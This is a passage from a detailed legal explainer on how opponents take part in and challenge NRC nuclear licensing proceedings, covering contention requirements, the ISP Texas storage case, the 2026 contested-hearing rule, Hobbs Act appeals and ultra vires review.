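Even well-prepared opponents can raise objections that fall outside the scope of a licensing case. The NRC does not let anyone challenge its regulations in an individual case unless it grants a waiver for special circumstances. This restriction was an obstacle to two of the main objections to the Texas site. Texas's environmental agency feared that "interim" storage would become permanent, but a 2014 NRC rule settles the environmental effects of keeping spent fuel after a license expires for all sites. The argument that later won in the Fifth Circuit, that the NRC lacks the power to license private off-site storage,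 contradicts the agency's 1980 regulations, so a board would probably have rejected it too. A challenger with a purely legal objection of this kind also needs a contention about the particular application to become a party.

### From a worry to a contention

Suppose a rancher lives six miles from a proposed storage site and worries about her water. Each of the invented drafts below fails at a different point.

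| Draft | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Storing nuclear waste here will poison our water." | It is not specific and has no basis. The rancher does not say how the waste would reach the water or what the applicant got wrong. |
| "No repository will ever open, so the casks will stay here until they rust and leak into the aquifer." | It is outside the scope. The NRC's 2014 rule covers storage after the license expires. |
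| "The safety report gives the wrong depth for a well twelve miles away." | It is not material. The error may be real, but correcting it would not change any finding the NRC has to make. |
| "The groundwater under the storage pads is shallower than the applicant claims, so the pads could shift in an earthquake." | It has no support. The issue matters for safety, but the rancher offers no measurements and no expert. |
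| The same claim, with a hydrologist's statement that shallow groundwater is common in the county. | It does not show a genuine dispute. The applicant drilled test holes at the site itself, and the hydrologist does not explain why those results are wrong. |

A version that a board could admit might read as follows:

> Section 2.5 of the safety report puts groundwater at least 90 feet below the storage pads. The applicant relied on four test holes it drilled during a drought. In the attached statement, a hydrologist reports water at 25 feet in three wells within a mile of the site after two wet years. Water at that depth would saturate soil that the applicant treated as dry when calculating how the pads would behave in an earthquake. The applicant has therefore not shown that the pads can withstand an earthquake, as 10 CFR 72.122(b) requires.

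The applicant's engineers might show that the pads would hold even in wet soil, but that would be a matter for the hearing. The rancher's worry has narrowed from the safety of her water to the stability of a concrete pad, because the applicant has to prove that the pad is stable. She has also had to find a hydrologist, get access to three wells and read a long technical report, all before the deadline.

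### What happened to the ISP petitions

Four sets of petitioners asked to join the ISP proceeding: the Sierra Club, Beyond Nuclear, a coalition of other environmental and anti-nuclear groups, and Fasken together with an association of Permian Basin landowners. The licensing board admitted only one contention, the Sierra Club's thirteenth, which was about the lizards.

Fasken's land and its oil and gas operations in the region gave it an affected interest, but these had no bearing on the quality of ISP's application. Fasken failed the separate test for contentions because each one had to meet all of the requirements in the rule, and the board found that none did.

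The Sierra Club's success was easy to undo because its contention was that the environmental report left something out, which NRC lawyers call a contention of omission. The applicant can defeat such a contention by supplying the missing information, as ISP did. To challenge the added material, the objector must then file a new or amended contention. A contention that the applicant's analysis is *wrong* is harder to write, but the applicant cannot defeat it just by adding information.

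Justice Gorsuch's dissent inaccurately describes the NRC as having denied all outside participation in the hearing. The board granted the Sierra Club's petition in August 2019, and the group was a party until at least the dismissal of its contention. The description also does not fit Texas, which had never asked to take part. He was closer to the truth about the practical result, since the board closed the case without an evidentiary hearing and no outsider ever questioned a witness or contested ISP's evidence before the judges.

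It is hard to tell how unusual this outcome was, because counts of successful petitions are scarce. The best available figures are from an NRC forecast reported in an investment newsletter article, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026). The agency expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. It expects to grant a request in about 60 percent of them and to hold an evidentiary hearing in about a third. These figures count proceedings, so they make admission look easier than it is for any one petitioner. The ISP case would count as one in which a request was granted, although the board turned away three of the four sets of petitioners and all but one of the Sierra Club's contentions.

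### The contested-hearing rule of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, the NRC announced a new rule for contested hearings, in which somebody opposes the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The rule, published on November 3, took effect on December 3 and applies to proceedings announced on or after that date. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Earlier cases often took years.

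Congress and the president pressed the NRC to move faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to complete hearings on certain reactor applications within two years of accepting them for review. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set a limit of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC explained in its March 2026 proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, that its old hearing schedule would usually far exceed those limits. The law firm Orrick supported the change in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), arguing that the old procedures had at times led to long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety or the environment.

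The final rule sorts cases into three tracks. Gayed gives these figures:

| | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A new reactor without an already approved design | Most license renewals and most changes that a licensee requests | Some small increases in a reactor's permitted power |
| Days to request a hearing | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Target for completing the hearing, in days after the notice | 262 | 217 | 147 to 162 |

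The target for a Standard case appears to be the sum of 60 days to file a petition, 25 for answers, seven for the reply, 35 for the board to rule on admission and 135 for it to decide the admitted contentions. The Focused target adds up the same way, with 30 days for the ruling and 110 for the decision. Both targets therefore assume a single round of contentions. According to Gayed, most whole proceedings should take 11 to 13.5 months, which presumably leaves room for later contentions. A board can extend its own deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances."

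The largest change is **when hearings begin**. Previously, a board would admit a contention and then usually wait for the NRC staff to finish its technical review before hearing evidence. Now the hearing starts as soon as practicable after the contention is admitted. Gayed lists two exceptions, for cases where the staff cannot yet take a position and cases where a party plans to ask for dismissal or a ruling without a hearing. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said a hearing could begin "within a matter of weeks."

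This will help an intervenor who has an expert ready and wants a quick answer, but it will hurt one who was counting on the staff's review to expose weaknesses in the application. That intervenor will often have to argue the case before the staff has made its findings, and then raise anything new as a late contention.

The March proposal would have restricted late contentions in several ways. The NRC planned to leave enough time for two full rounds of litigation, one on contentions filed by the initial deadline and another on those that arose later. The proposal would also have set a "Standard Record Closure Date," normally the date the board was due to decide the first round. After that date, a petitioner would have had to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, because the NRC meant to reserve reopening for critical issues. Finally, a late contention would not have counted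 as pending until the board found good cause for the delay. The NRC must complete any hearing before it can issue some kinds of license, so it did not want opponents to hold up a license merely by filing a new contention.

The "Standard Hearing Completion Date" in the final rule resembles the proposed closure date. According to Newsroom America, the NRC must publicly state in each hearing notice when it intends to finish. Neither Newsroom America nor Gayed links this date to the test for reopening the record.

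After receiving 33 separate comments, the NRC dropped two of its more contentious proposals and added 10 to 20 days to several of the deadlines for decisions. The first proposal would have split the decision on admission into separate rulings on affected interest and on contentions. Pillsbury, another law firm, had explained the split as an attempt to save effort, presumably because a board need not study the contentions of someone who has no stake in the case. The second proposal would have required petitioners to include more of their evidence and arguments in their first filing. People can still represent themselves.

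The NRC's rules have also allowed discretionary intervention by people who cannot show an affected interest but could help the board build a sound record. This applies only if the board has already admitted another petitioner with a valid contention. Gayed's account of the new rule does not mention discretionary intervention, so a petitioner would need to check whether the current regulation still allows it. It would not have helped Fasken, which had an affected interest but no valid contention.

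The NRC estimates net savings of $67.4 million from 2026 to 2030, up from $51.7 million in the proposal. Applicants would receive about half of the savings. The agency expects an applicant's work on a contested case to fall from 3,925 hours to 3,025. These forecasts depend on boards meeting much tighter deadlines. Under the old schedule, the evidence stage was supposed to take about nine months but took substantially longer on average.

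Gayed describes the rule as a change in timing, since the NRC kept the same definition of an affected interest and the same requirements for a contention. But having less time makes those requirements harder to meet. The rancher in the example needed a hydrologist and well measurements, and fewer people who don't already have an expert will be able to prepare a contention in 30 or 45 days instead of 60. The effect is smallest on the Standard track, where petitioners keep the full 60 days. On its nuclear regulation blog, *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis says it expects the new deadlines to require more work early in a case from everyone involved.

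An intervenor who loses before the board may still be appealing when the applicant receives its license. In the proposal, the NRC explained that a board's decision takes effect immediately by default, even if someone appeals to the Commission, and that the 18-month and one-year limits do not cover appeals.

### Speaking at a mandatory hearing

The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to hold a hearing on every application to build a commercial reactor, even if nobody objects. At this mandatory hearing, the applicant and the NRC staff testify as a check on the agency's own work. Storage sites do not need one, so the ISP case did not involve one.

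The NRC changed these hearings in 2026 as well. It used to hold them after the staff had finished their review, mainly to confirm that the review was adequate. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported in June that the agency would now hold them early, when it thinks public input is most useful. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) also says the new policy emphasizes early public participation. A companion rule, NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened the procedures starting May 15.

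Speaking at a mandatory hearing does not make someone a party to the case. In the hearing provision, Congress told the NRC to admit affected persons who *request* a hearing, but the separate sentence requiring the mandatory hearing does not mention admitting anyone. The NRC's regulations make the same distinction. Since May 2026, the eCFR text has applied the rules on intervention to contested cases and excluded uncontested ones, except for those on uranium enrichment plants. A speaker who has not petitioned therefore has no way to become a party at a mandatory hearing. The Supreme Court's comparison of public comments to amicus briefs fits well here, because the agency invites the speaker's views and may act on them without giving the speaker any rights in the case.

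The new timing makes the mistake easier to make, because an early mandatory hearing could take place while the period for petitions is still running, or soon after it ends. A neighbor who only speaks at the hearing will be in the same position as Texas was after it commented on the draft environmental statement. So will a member of the public who only makes a short statement in a contested case. The NRC does not treat these statements as evidence.

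### Whether the NRC may require contentions at all

Congress wrote that the NRC "shall admit" any person who asks for a hearing and whose interest may be affected, and it did not mention contentions. Read literally, this required the NRC to admit Fasken, so Gorsuch doubted that the contention rule is lawful. The majority did not resolve the question.

The NRC's best reply is that a board has nothing to hear if a person with an affected interest has no disagreement with the application that the agency could resolve. The Act does not describe what a hearing must involve, and it gives the NRC a general power to make rules to carry out the law. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument in *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974). It held that the hearing provision gives nobody an automatic right to intervene and that the agency may ask people to specify what they object to. Four years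 later, in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC*, the Supreme Court wrote that intervenors in a reactor case had to "structure their participation so that it is meaningful."

At the time of those decisions, a petitioner had to state a contention and its basis with reasonable specificity but did not have to produce evidence. In 1989 the NRC added today's requirements to give supporting facts or expert opinion and to show a genuine dispute with the applicant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that Congress had promised a hearing on every issue material to the license and that the new rule would shut out people who needed the hearing process to uncover the facts. It also objected that the NRC staff publish their safety and environmental findings after the deadline for contentions.

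The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1990). It relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Because the Act does not define a hearing, the court found that the NRC could set conditions for getting one. It distinguished a 1984 case, also brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, in which it had struck down an NRC rule that kept the results of emergency drills out of licensing hearings. Because the NRC considered those drills in its licensing decisions, it had to let people contest them. The 1989 rule left every material issue open to challenge and regulated only how and when to raise it. Since the 1990 case challenged the rule as a whole, people could still argue later that the NRC had applied it unfairly in a particular case.

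The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still conclude that Congress gave an agency discretion. This weakens the reasoning of the 1990 decision, but the D.C. Circuit is still likely to follow it, because the Court also said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law and that reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn them. Other appeals courts were never bound by the 1990 decision, and one of them could interpret the hearing provision for itself.

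Both sides would have serious arguments before such a court. The challenger could argue that "shall" is mandatory and that the only qualification in the text is an affected interest. The challenger could also point to 1992, when Congress amended the same provision for one type of hearing, held shortly before a newly built reactor starts up. People who request that hearing must make an initial showing that the plant has not met, or will not meet, the standards in its license. Congress would hardly have needed to add this requirement if the NRC could already demand such a showing from everyone. The NRC could answer that Congress knew about the general contention rule in 1992 and left it alone when amending the provision.

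Older precedent supports the NRC here, and it does not depend on *Chevron*. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), a law entitled drug makers to a hearing before the Food and Drug Administration withdrew approval of a drug. The Supreme Court let the agency refuse a hearing to a company that could not point to the kind of studies the law required. On this view, an agency may refuse a hearing that could not change the result, even when the law grants a right to one.

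The comparison is incomplete because the drug company could still challenge the withdrawal in court. Someone who fails the NRC's contention test loses the hearing and, after *NRC v. Texas*, the right to challenge the license itself under the Hobbs Act. The D.C. Circuit approved the test as a way to run hearings efficiently, but the test now also determines who may sue. That gives a court good reason to read "shall admit" more carefully than the judges did in 1990, though it does not make the test unlawful.

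Requirements that a petitioner name a specific issue relevant to the license are the most likely to survive. They define what the hearing is about and resemble what the D.C. Circuit accepted in 1974. The demand for evidence at the outset is more vulnerable because it excludes people who have a real objection but cannot prove it yet. The NRC would probably still win, because it has required contentions in some form for more than half a century and Congress has revised the hearing provision during that time without objecting.

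The 2026 rule could give challengers a narrower and more promising case. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit accepted an early deadline partly because petitioners could raise new issues when new information appeared. If a board refused to consider a well-supported contention about an important safety finding that NRC staff published after the hearing closed, the refusal would look more like the ban on contesting emergency drills that the court rejected in 1984. The NRC wrote in March that its deadlines would give parties reasonable time "to meaningfully raise" disputed issues. The rule is only days old, and no board has yet had to show that the deadlines allow this.

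## When the agency refuses

If the licensing board rejects a petition, the petitioner can still go to court under the Hobbs Act, but only to challenge the rejection. The appeal goes first to the NRC's commissioners, then to a federal court of appeals, and then to the Supreme Court. Fasken stopped after the court of appeals and left out its most important legal argument.

### From the licensing board to the courts

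Under the rules that governed the ISP case, a petitioner had 25 days to appeal to the commissioners and explain why the board should have granted the petition. The NRC proposed in March 2026 to speed up these appeals, so the deadline may have changed. Petitioners must appeal to the commissioners before asking a court to review the board's decision. In the Holtec case, Fasken did not appeal to the commissioners when the board rejected one of its contentions, and the D.C. Circuit then declined to consider that contention.

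If the commissioners uphold the refusal, the petitioner has 60 days to go to a court of appeals. A refused petitioner counts as a party for this purpose, but only "in a limited sense" that covers the dispute over its own request to join, as Rao (2024) explained in the Holtec case, *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The petitioner must also show that the refusal harmed it. The Holtec petitioners did so with sworn statements from members and employees who lived or worked a few miles from the site.

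The petitioner also has to challenge the right order. Beyond Nuclear, which opposed both storage projects, first asked the NRC to dismiss the applications. The NRC told it to raise its objections in a petition to intervene. Beyond Nuclear challenged that response in court, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in June 2019 because the response was not a final order. Beyond Nuclear later challenged ISP's license, and the court dismissed that case too, because the NRC had not admitted the group as a party. It could instead challenge the commissioners' decision upholding the refusal to admit it.

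In court, a petitioner should make two arguments. The first is that the NRC misapplied its own rules. This argument is hard to win because a court will overturn the refusal only if it was unreasonable or contrary to law. Judges do, however, decide for themselves whether a contention raised a genuine legal dispute. In the Holtec case, a hydrology expert for the Sierra Club and its allies wrote that Holtec had relied on only one effective monitoring well. The company had drilled five wells and submitted the records, but the expert did not address them. Rao held that the NRC could reasonably reject the contention.

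The other argument is that the contention requirements are unlawful. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit would reject it, because panels have to follow the court's 1990 decision upholding the requirements. A petitioner should still make the argument so that the full court or the Supreme Court can consider it later. The age of the rules should not prevent the challenge, because since *Functional Music v. FCC* (1958) the D.C. Circuit has let people challenge the substance of an old regulation when an agency applies it to them.

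A petitioner who loses before the panel has 45 days to ask the full court to rehear the case and 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take it. A timely rehearing request restarts the 90 days once the court rules on it. These requests rarely succeed, but without them the panel's decision becomes final. After the D.C. Circuit dismissed their challenge to a uranium enrichment license on November 15, 2022, Beyond Nuclear and a local group asked for rehearing on December 30, the last possible day. The court denied the request on January 17 in *Ohio Nuclear-Free Network and Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), after none of its judges called for a vote. The groups then had until April 17 to go to the Supreme Court.

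### What Fasken left out

The D.C. Circuit rejected Fasken's appeal in *Don't Waste Michigan v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), a five-page unpublished judgment that also covered the other refused petitioners. Fasken argued that it had a right to intervene under the NRC's rules, but not that the rules conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. It did not ask for rehearing or Supreme Court review.

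Fasken may also have lost the chance to defend its original contentions. Its court filing named two decisions by the commissioners. In December 2020 they upheld the board's rulings on the original petitions, and in June 2021 they refused to admit a new contention or reopen the record. The D.C. Circuit treated Fasken as appealing only the 2021 decision and did not discuss the original contentions. It held that Fasken had not shown good cause for filing the new contention late, and therefore could not meet the stricter test for reopening the record either.

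Fasken went to court about eight months after the December 2020 decision. It could have argued that the decision was not final for it while its new contention was pending, but the court did not consider the point. The environmental groups were more careful and sued within 60 days of the decision.

The calendar below combines dates from the NRC's *Litigation Status Report* (2023) and the court rulings. The two 2023 deadlines come from applying the 45-day and 90-day limits to Fasken's case.

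| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 23, 2019 | The licensing board rejects Fasken's petition. |
| December 2020 | The commissioners uphold the board's rulings on the petitions. |
| February 2, 2021 | The first environmental groups challenge their refusals in the D.C. Circuit. |
| March 5, 2021 | The D.C. Circuit puts those cases on hold with the parties' consent. |
| June 2021 | The commissioners reject Fasken's late contention. |
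| August 20, 2021 | Fasken goes to the D.C. Circuit. |
| September 13, 2021 | The NRC issues the license. |
| September 23, 2021 | Texas challenges the license in the Fifth Circuit. |
| November 15, 2021 | Fasken challenges the license in the Fifth Circuit, and three environmental groups challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. |
| August 29, 2022 | The Fifth Circuit hears argument. |
| November 10, 2022 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument. |
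| January 25, 2023 | The D.C. Circuit rules against Fasken and the other refused petitioners. |
| March 13, 2023 | Fasken's time to request rehearing runs out. |
| April 25, 2023 | Fasken's time to go to the Supreme Court runs out. |
| August 25, 2023 | The Fifth Circuit cancels the license. |
| June 18, 2025 | The Supreme Court reverses the Fifth Circuit. |

Fasken was still waiting for the Fifth Circuit to rule when it had to decide whether to continue its D.C. Circuit appeal. After the Fifth Circuit canceled the license, the earlier loss may have seemed unimportant, but by then it was too late to appeal it.

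### Why the second lawsuit could not reopen the refusal

Fasken told the Supreme Court that the NRC should have admitted it to the licensing proceeding, and that the D.C. Circuit's judgment did not prevent it from making that argument in another court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh called this a collateral attack, an attempt to use a different lawsuit to reopen a question that an earlier judgment settled. Fasken had filed the Fifth Circuit case 14 months before it lost in the D.C. Circuit, but once that judgment was final, it could no longer contest its exclusion anywhere else.

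Fasken had a reasonable reply, since the D.C. Circuit had never ruled in its case on whether the contention rules were lawful. In ordinary litigation, one form of preclusion covers only issues the parties actually contested. Another prevents a losing party from bringing the same claim again with arguments it could have made the first time. Kavanaugh did not invoke either doctrine by name, but his reasoning resembles the second, because Fasken could have challenged the rules in the D.C. Circuit and did not.

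He was right on this point, because the Hobbs Act gives a refused petitioner 60 days to challenge the refusal, and that limit would mean little if the petitioner could save its best argument for another court. The Fifth Circuit could also have avoided the conflict. In December 2021 the NRC asked it to dismiss Fasken's case or send it to the D.C. Circuit, which could then have considered the refusal and the license together. The Fifth Circuit put off deciding that request until it ruled on the whole case.

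Kavanaugh's comparison with intervention in ordinary lawsuits rests on *Marino v. Ortiz* (1988), in which New York police officers objected to a settlement over promotions to sergeant. The Supreme Court held that they could not appeal because they had taken their objections to the trial judge without joining the lawsuit. It said they should have tried to intervene for the purpose of appealing, because they could have appealed a refusal. Texas was in a similar position after commenting on the draft environmental statement, while Fasken was more like someone who had tried to intervene and been refused.

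The comparison is less convincing on what outsiders lose, because someone refused intervention loses more at the NRC than they usually would in court. A court judgment generally does not bind people who were not parties. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), a year after *Marino*, the Supreme Court let white firefighters in Birmingham, Alabama, bring their own lawsuit over promotions made under a settlement they had not joined. Congress later restricted such lawsuits in employment cases, but the general principle remains. Under the Hobbs Act, a neighbor of a nuclear site usually has no comparable second chance to challenge the license.

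### When the license comes first

Appealing a refusal does not stop the NRC from processing the application. If the board has admitted nobody, there is no contested hearing, and the agency can issue the license once its staff complete their reviews. It can normally issue the license after a contested hearing too, even if an intervenor appeals.

The courts can add to the delay. In the Holtec case, the NRC agreed that its refusals were final orders but asked the D.C. Circuit to wait, because the appeals would be unnecessary if the NRC denied the license. The court put the first case on hold in October 2020 and did not resume until the NRC had issued the license in 2023. It ruled in August 2024, more than four years after the commissioners had first upheld the refusals. If a court waits and the NRC grants the license, the applicant may start building before the court decides whether opponents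 should have had a hearing.

To prevent this, a petitioner can ask for a stay, an order that suspends the license during the appeal. The petitioner normally has to ask the agency first, and the NRC's rules allow only days to do so. Both the NRC and the courts consider whether the petitioner is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and what the public interest requires. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court called the first two factors the most critical.

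Irreparable harm is hard to show when a license is new, because construction may not have started. A neighbor of the ISP site could have cited the danger of radiation, but the company could not store fuel until it had customers and a facility. The Hobbs Act also presents a legal difficulty. It lets a court suspend the order it is reviewing, which for a refused petitioner is the refusal, and suspending the refusal would not automatically suspend the license. The petitioner would have to persuade the court that the license must be suspended too for a later victory to still be useful.

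If a court finds the refusal wrong after the NRC has issued the license, it can order the agency to reconsider the petition or hold a hearing. It may also cancel the license, as the D.C. Circuit canceled the agency's order in *Loveland*. But courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency corrects it. The D.C. Circuit's usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), where it weighed the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption that canceling its decision would cause. This test makes cancellation less likely once a facility is operating.

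Even an admitted party that proves its claim may not get the license canceled, as the Oglala Sioux Tribe's case shows. The NRC licensed a uranium mine in South Dakota in 2014, and a licensing board later found that the agency had not adequately studied the mine's effects on the tribe's cultural resources. The commissioners left the license in force because the tribe had not shown irreparable harm. In *Oglala Sioux Tribe v. NRC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not keep a license in force for that reason after finding a significant gap in its environmental review, but the court sent the case back without canceling the license.

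A refused petitioner also needs to protect its right to challenge the license. The U.S. Supreme Court said that someone who wins an appeal over intervention can then become a party and challenge the licensing decision, but by then the 60-day deadline for challenging the license may have passed. The safest course is to file a second case within 60 days of the license and ask the court to decide the refusal first. Beyond Nuclear filed such a case in the ISP dispute. The D.C. Circuit dismissed it only after upholding the refusal, so filing early would have mattered if Beyond Nuclear had won its challenge to the refusal.

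### What an admitted party can take to court

An admitted party can challenge the license itself. If it loses a contention after a hearing, it can ask a court to decide whether the NRC handled the issue lawfully. It can also challenge the board's rejection of its other contentions, but for those, the court will decide whether the NRC should have heard them, as it would for a refused petitioner.

Party status can delay an appeal. A petitioner can appeal to the commissioners immediately if the board rejects all of its contentions, but generally has to wait until the board finishes the case if even one is admitted. The courts also expect admitted parties to wait for a final order. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit declined to hear most of the Oglala Sioux Tribe's claims because the NRC had not finished with them. The court ruled against the tribe on those claims in August 2022, eight years after the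 NRC issued the license.

**A party can lose an issue by not pressing it at each stage.** NRC regulations require parties to ask the commissioners for review before going to court. In *Vermont Department of Public Service v. United States* (2012), Vermont and an environmental group argued that the NRC had renewed a reactor's license without a required water-quality certificate. Both were parties to the licensing proceeding, but the D.C. Circuit refused to consider the objection because they had not properly raised it with the commissioners. The court held that it had the power to excuse such a failure but did not use it.

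Texas and Fasken could have lost on the same requirement even if the NRC had admitted them, since neither had told the agency that it lacked authority to license private off-site storage. In the Holtec case, the Sierra Club and its allies made that argument to the licensing board, which rejected it, but they did not pursue it before the commissioners. Their lawyer conceded this in court, and Rao declined to rule on the argument.

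A party whose last contention is dismissed can appeal the dismissal to the commissioners and then to a court. It can also propose another contention if new information appears, but once the board has closed the case, the party must meet the stricter test for reopening the record. It is less clear whether the party may still challenge the license itself.

The Sierra Club could have tested this in the ISP case after the board dismissed its only admitted contention. The group challenged both the dismissal and the license in the D.C. Circuit, which ordered it and its allies to explain in their opening brief why the court had jurisdiction. They did so only in their reply brief, so the court held that they had forfeited any argument that they were parties aggrieved by the license. It did not consider whether the Sierra Club's earlier admission was enough.

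Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *NRC v. Texas*, an intervenor whose admitted contentions have all failed probably remains a party. Admission makes someone a party to the whole licensing proceeding, and nothing in the hearing provision ends that status when a contention fails. The NRC could reply that a party with no remaining contentions has nothing left to contest, but that argument better supports limiting the issues the party may raise than denying that it was ever a party. Until a court decides the question, an intervenor in this position should challenge both the dismissal and the license, each within 60 days, and explain its party status in its opening brief.

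### A ruling on the merits in July 2026

Two of the groups that failed in the ISP case later got a decision on the merits by challenging a regulation instead of a license. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Garcia (2026) rejected their arguments about renewing reactor licenses after considering them in detail.

The NRC may renew a reactor's license for up to 20 years at a time. To avoid repeating the same environmental research for every plant, it settles common issues in a generic impact statement. In the 2024 version, it settled 59 of 80 issues for all plants, including the risk of accidents that badly damage a reactor's core. It rated the environmental impact of these accidents as "small" because they are very unlikely. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club argued that the agency had not properly considered aging equipment or the effects of climate change on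 storms and floods.

On July 21, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's analysis. The agency's new risk estimates were on average about 120 times lower than its cautious 1996 figures, which the agency had already considered small. The groups offered no estimate suggesting that aging or climate change could erase that difference. The court also gave the NRC considerable freedom to decide how closely to study each factor. It refused to consider the groups' argument that the NRC had treated climate risks inconsistently, because they first made it in their reply brief.

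The groups did not need to intervene, since commenting is normally enough to become a party to a rulemaking. *Petitioners' Final Opening Brief* (Curran and Leary, 2025), written by the groups' lawyers, identified the order under review as a regulation published on August 6, 2024, relied on the Hobbs Act for jurisdiction, and described the groups' comments on the draft. The groups had standing because they had members living near affected reactors. Garcia did not discuss party status, so the decision is an example of this route to court but not new authority for it.

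Beyond Nuclear (2025) reports that it went to court on October 7, 2024. That was the last possible day, because the sixtieth day after publication was a Saturday. By the same count, people who commented on the NRC's new hearing rule have until January 4, 2027 to challenge it.

A challenge to a generic rule cannot deal with every problem at a particular plant. Opponents can still ask the NRC to waive the rule because of special circumstances, or petition to intervene with evidence about one reactor. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club sought to join the license renewal for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and asked the NRC to put that case on hold (*Hearing Request, Petition to Intervene, and Request to Hold Proceeding in Abeyance*, 2025). They filed on July 29, 2025, the deadline, which was 60 days after the hearing notice. If they had waited for the court's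 decision, they would have missed the deadline by almost a year.

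## Routes to court without party status

Someone who never became a party to a licensing proceeding cannot challenge the license under the Hobbs Act, but a few other routes to court remain. Only ultra vires review could get the license itself canceled, and it almost never succeeds. Through the other routes, a nonparty can challenge the regulation behind the license, a related decision, or the agency's reading of the law in a separate dispute.

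### How ultra vires review began

Before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, people harmed by a federal official often had no statute to sue under, but courts sometimes heard their cases anyway. The classic example is the Supreme Court's *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902). The school, in Nevada, Missouri, taught that the mind could cure many illnesses, and it treated patients by mail. It received about 3,000 letters and at least $1,000 a day. In May 1900 the Postmaster General decided that the business was a fraud and ordered the local postmaster to return its mail, marked "fraudulent."

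The Court accepted that Congress could keep swindlers from using the mail. But it held that the fraud statutes covered only false statements of fact, and nobody could prove that an opinion about the healing power of the mind was false. On the facts the school alleged, the Postmaster General had no authority to withhold its letters. The justices reasoned that without help from the courts, the school would be subject to an official's "uncontrolled and arbitrary action."

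In 1902, a clear mistake about what a statute covered was enough for a court to review an agency's action. Texas and Fasken made a similar claim, that the NRC had licensed something outside its statutes. But the school had no other adequate remedy, and Congress had not yet passed general laws on how to sue an agency.

Once Congress had passed such laws, the Supreme Court had to decide how much of the older kind of lawsuit survived. The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A union asked the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, to let it represent the 233 professional employees at a Westinghouse plant. The Board added nine employees who were not professionals and refused to let the professionals vote on including them. By law, the Board "shall not" approve a mixed group unless most of the professionals vote for it.

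On appeal the Board argued only that the court had no power to hear the case, because decisions about the makeup of a bargaining group are not final orders under the labor statute. The Supreme Court ruled for the union's president, who had brought the suit. The Court reasoned that Congress had given the professionals a right, that the Board had used a power Congress had "specifically withheld," and that the professionals had no other way to enforce their right.

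Justice William Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter. He pointed out that Congress had deliberately kept these decisions out of court because long lawsuits delayed bargaining and led to strikes. He also predicted that ingenious lawyers would find "unlawful action" in other cases.

### How the Court narrowed it

The Supreme Court case *Boire v. Greyhound Corp.* (1964) arose from a union election that the National Labor Relations Board had ordered among porters, janitors and maids at four Florida bus terminals. A contractor hired and paid the workers, but the Board found that Greyhound controlled enough of their work to be their employer too. Greyhound persuaded a district court to stop the election on the ground that the Board had exceeded its powers.

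The justices reversed. Greyhound's degree of control was mainly a question of fact, whereas *Kyne* had depended only on the wording of the statute. Greyhound could also get to court later by refusing to bargain and then contesting the Board's unfair labor practice charge. That would take longer, but Congress had intended the delay.

In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System v. MCorp Financial, Inc.* (1991), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit for reading *Kyne* too broadly. MCorp, a bankrupt bank holding company, wanted to stop the Federal Reserve from enforcing a regulation that required such companies to support their struggling banks. The Fifth Circuit had held that *Kyne* let courts review any agency action that allegedly exceeded the agency's authority.

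The Supreme Court saw two important differences from *Kyne*. First, MCorp could challenge the regulation in an appeals court if the Federal Reserve found that MCorp had broken it. Second, Congress had expressly barred courts from interfering with such proceedings before that appeal, while in *Kyne* the National Labor Relations Board could argue only that Congress had implied a bar.

### The Fifth Circuit's exception to the Hobbs Act

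When Texas and Fasken sued, the Fifth Circuit relied mainly on its own exception to the party-status requirement, which came from a footnote in its 1982 decision *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission*. In that case, trucking companies and their associations had complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was ignoring an earlier ruling by the court in many cases, and they wanted the court to reopen those cases.

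The Fifth Circuit accepted the usual rule that only parties may sue under the Hobbs Act, and the D.C. Circuit cited its decision in support of that rule a year later, in *Simmons*. But in a footnote, the Fifth Circuit said that in rare cases a nonparty could sue by claiming either that the agency had exceeded its power or that the statute giving the agency its power was unconstitutional.

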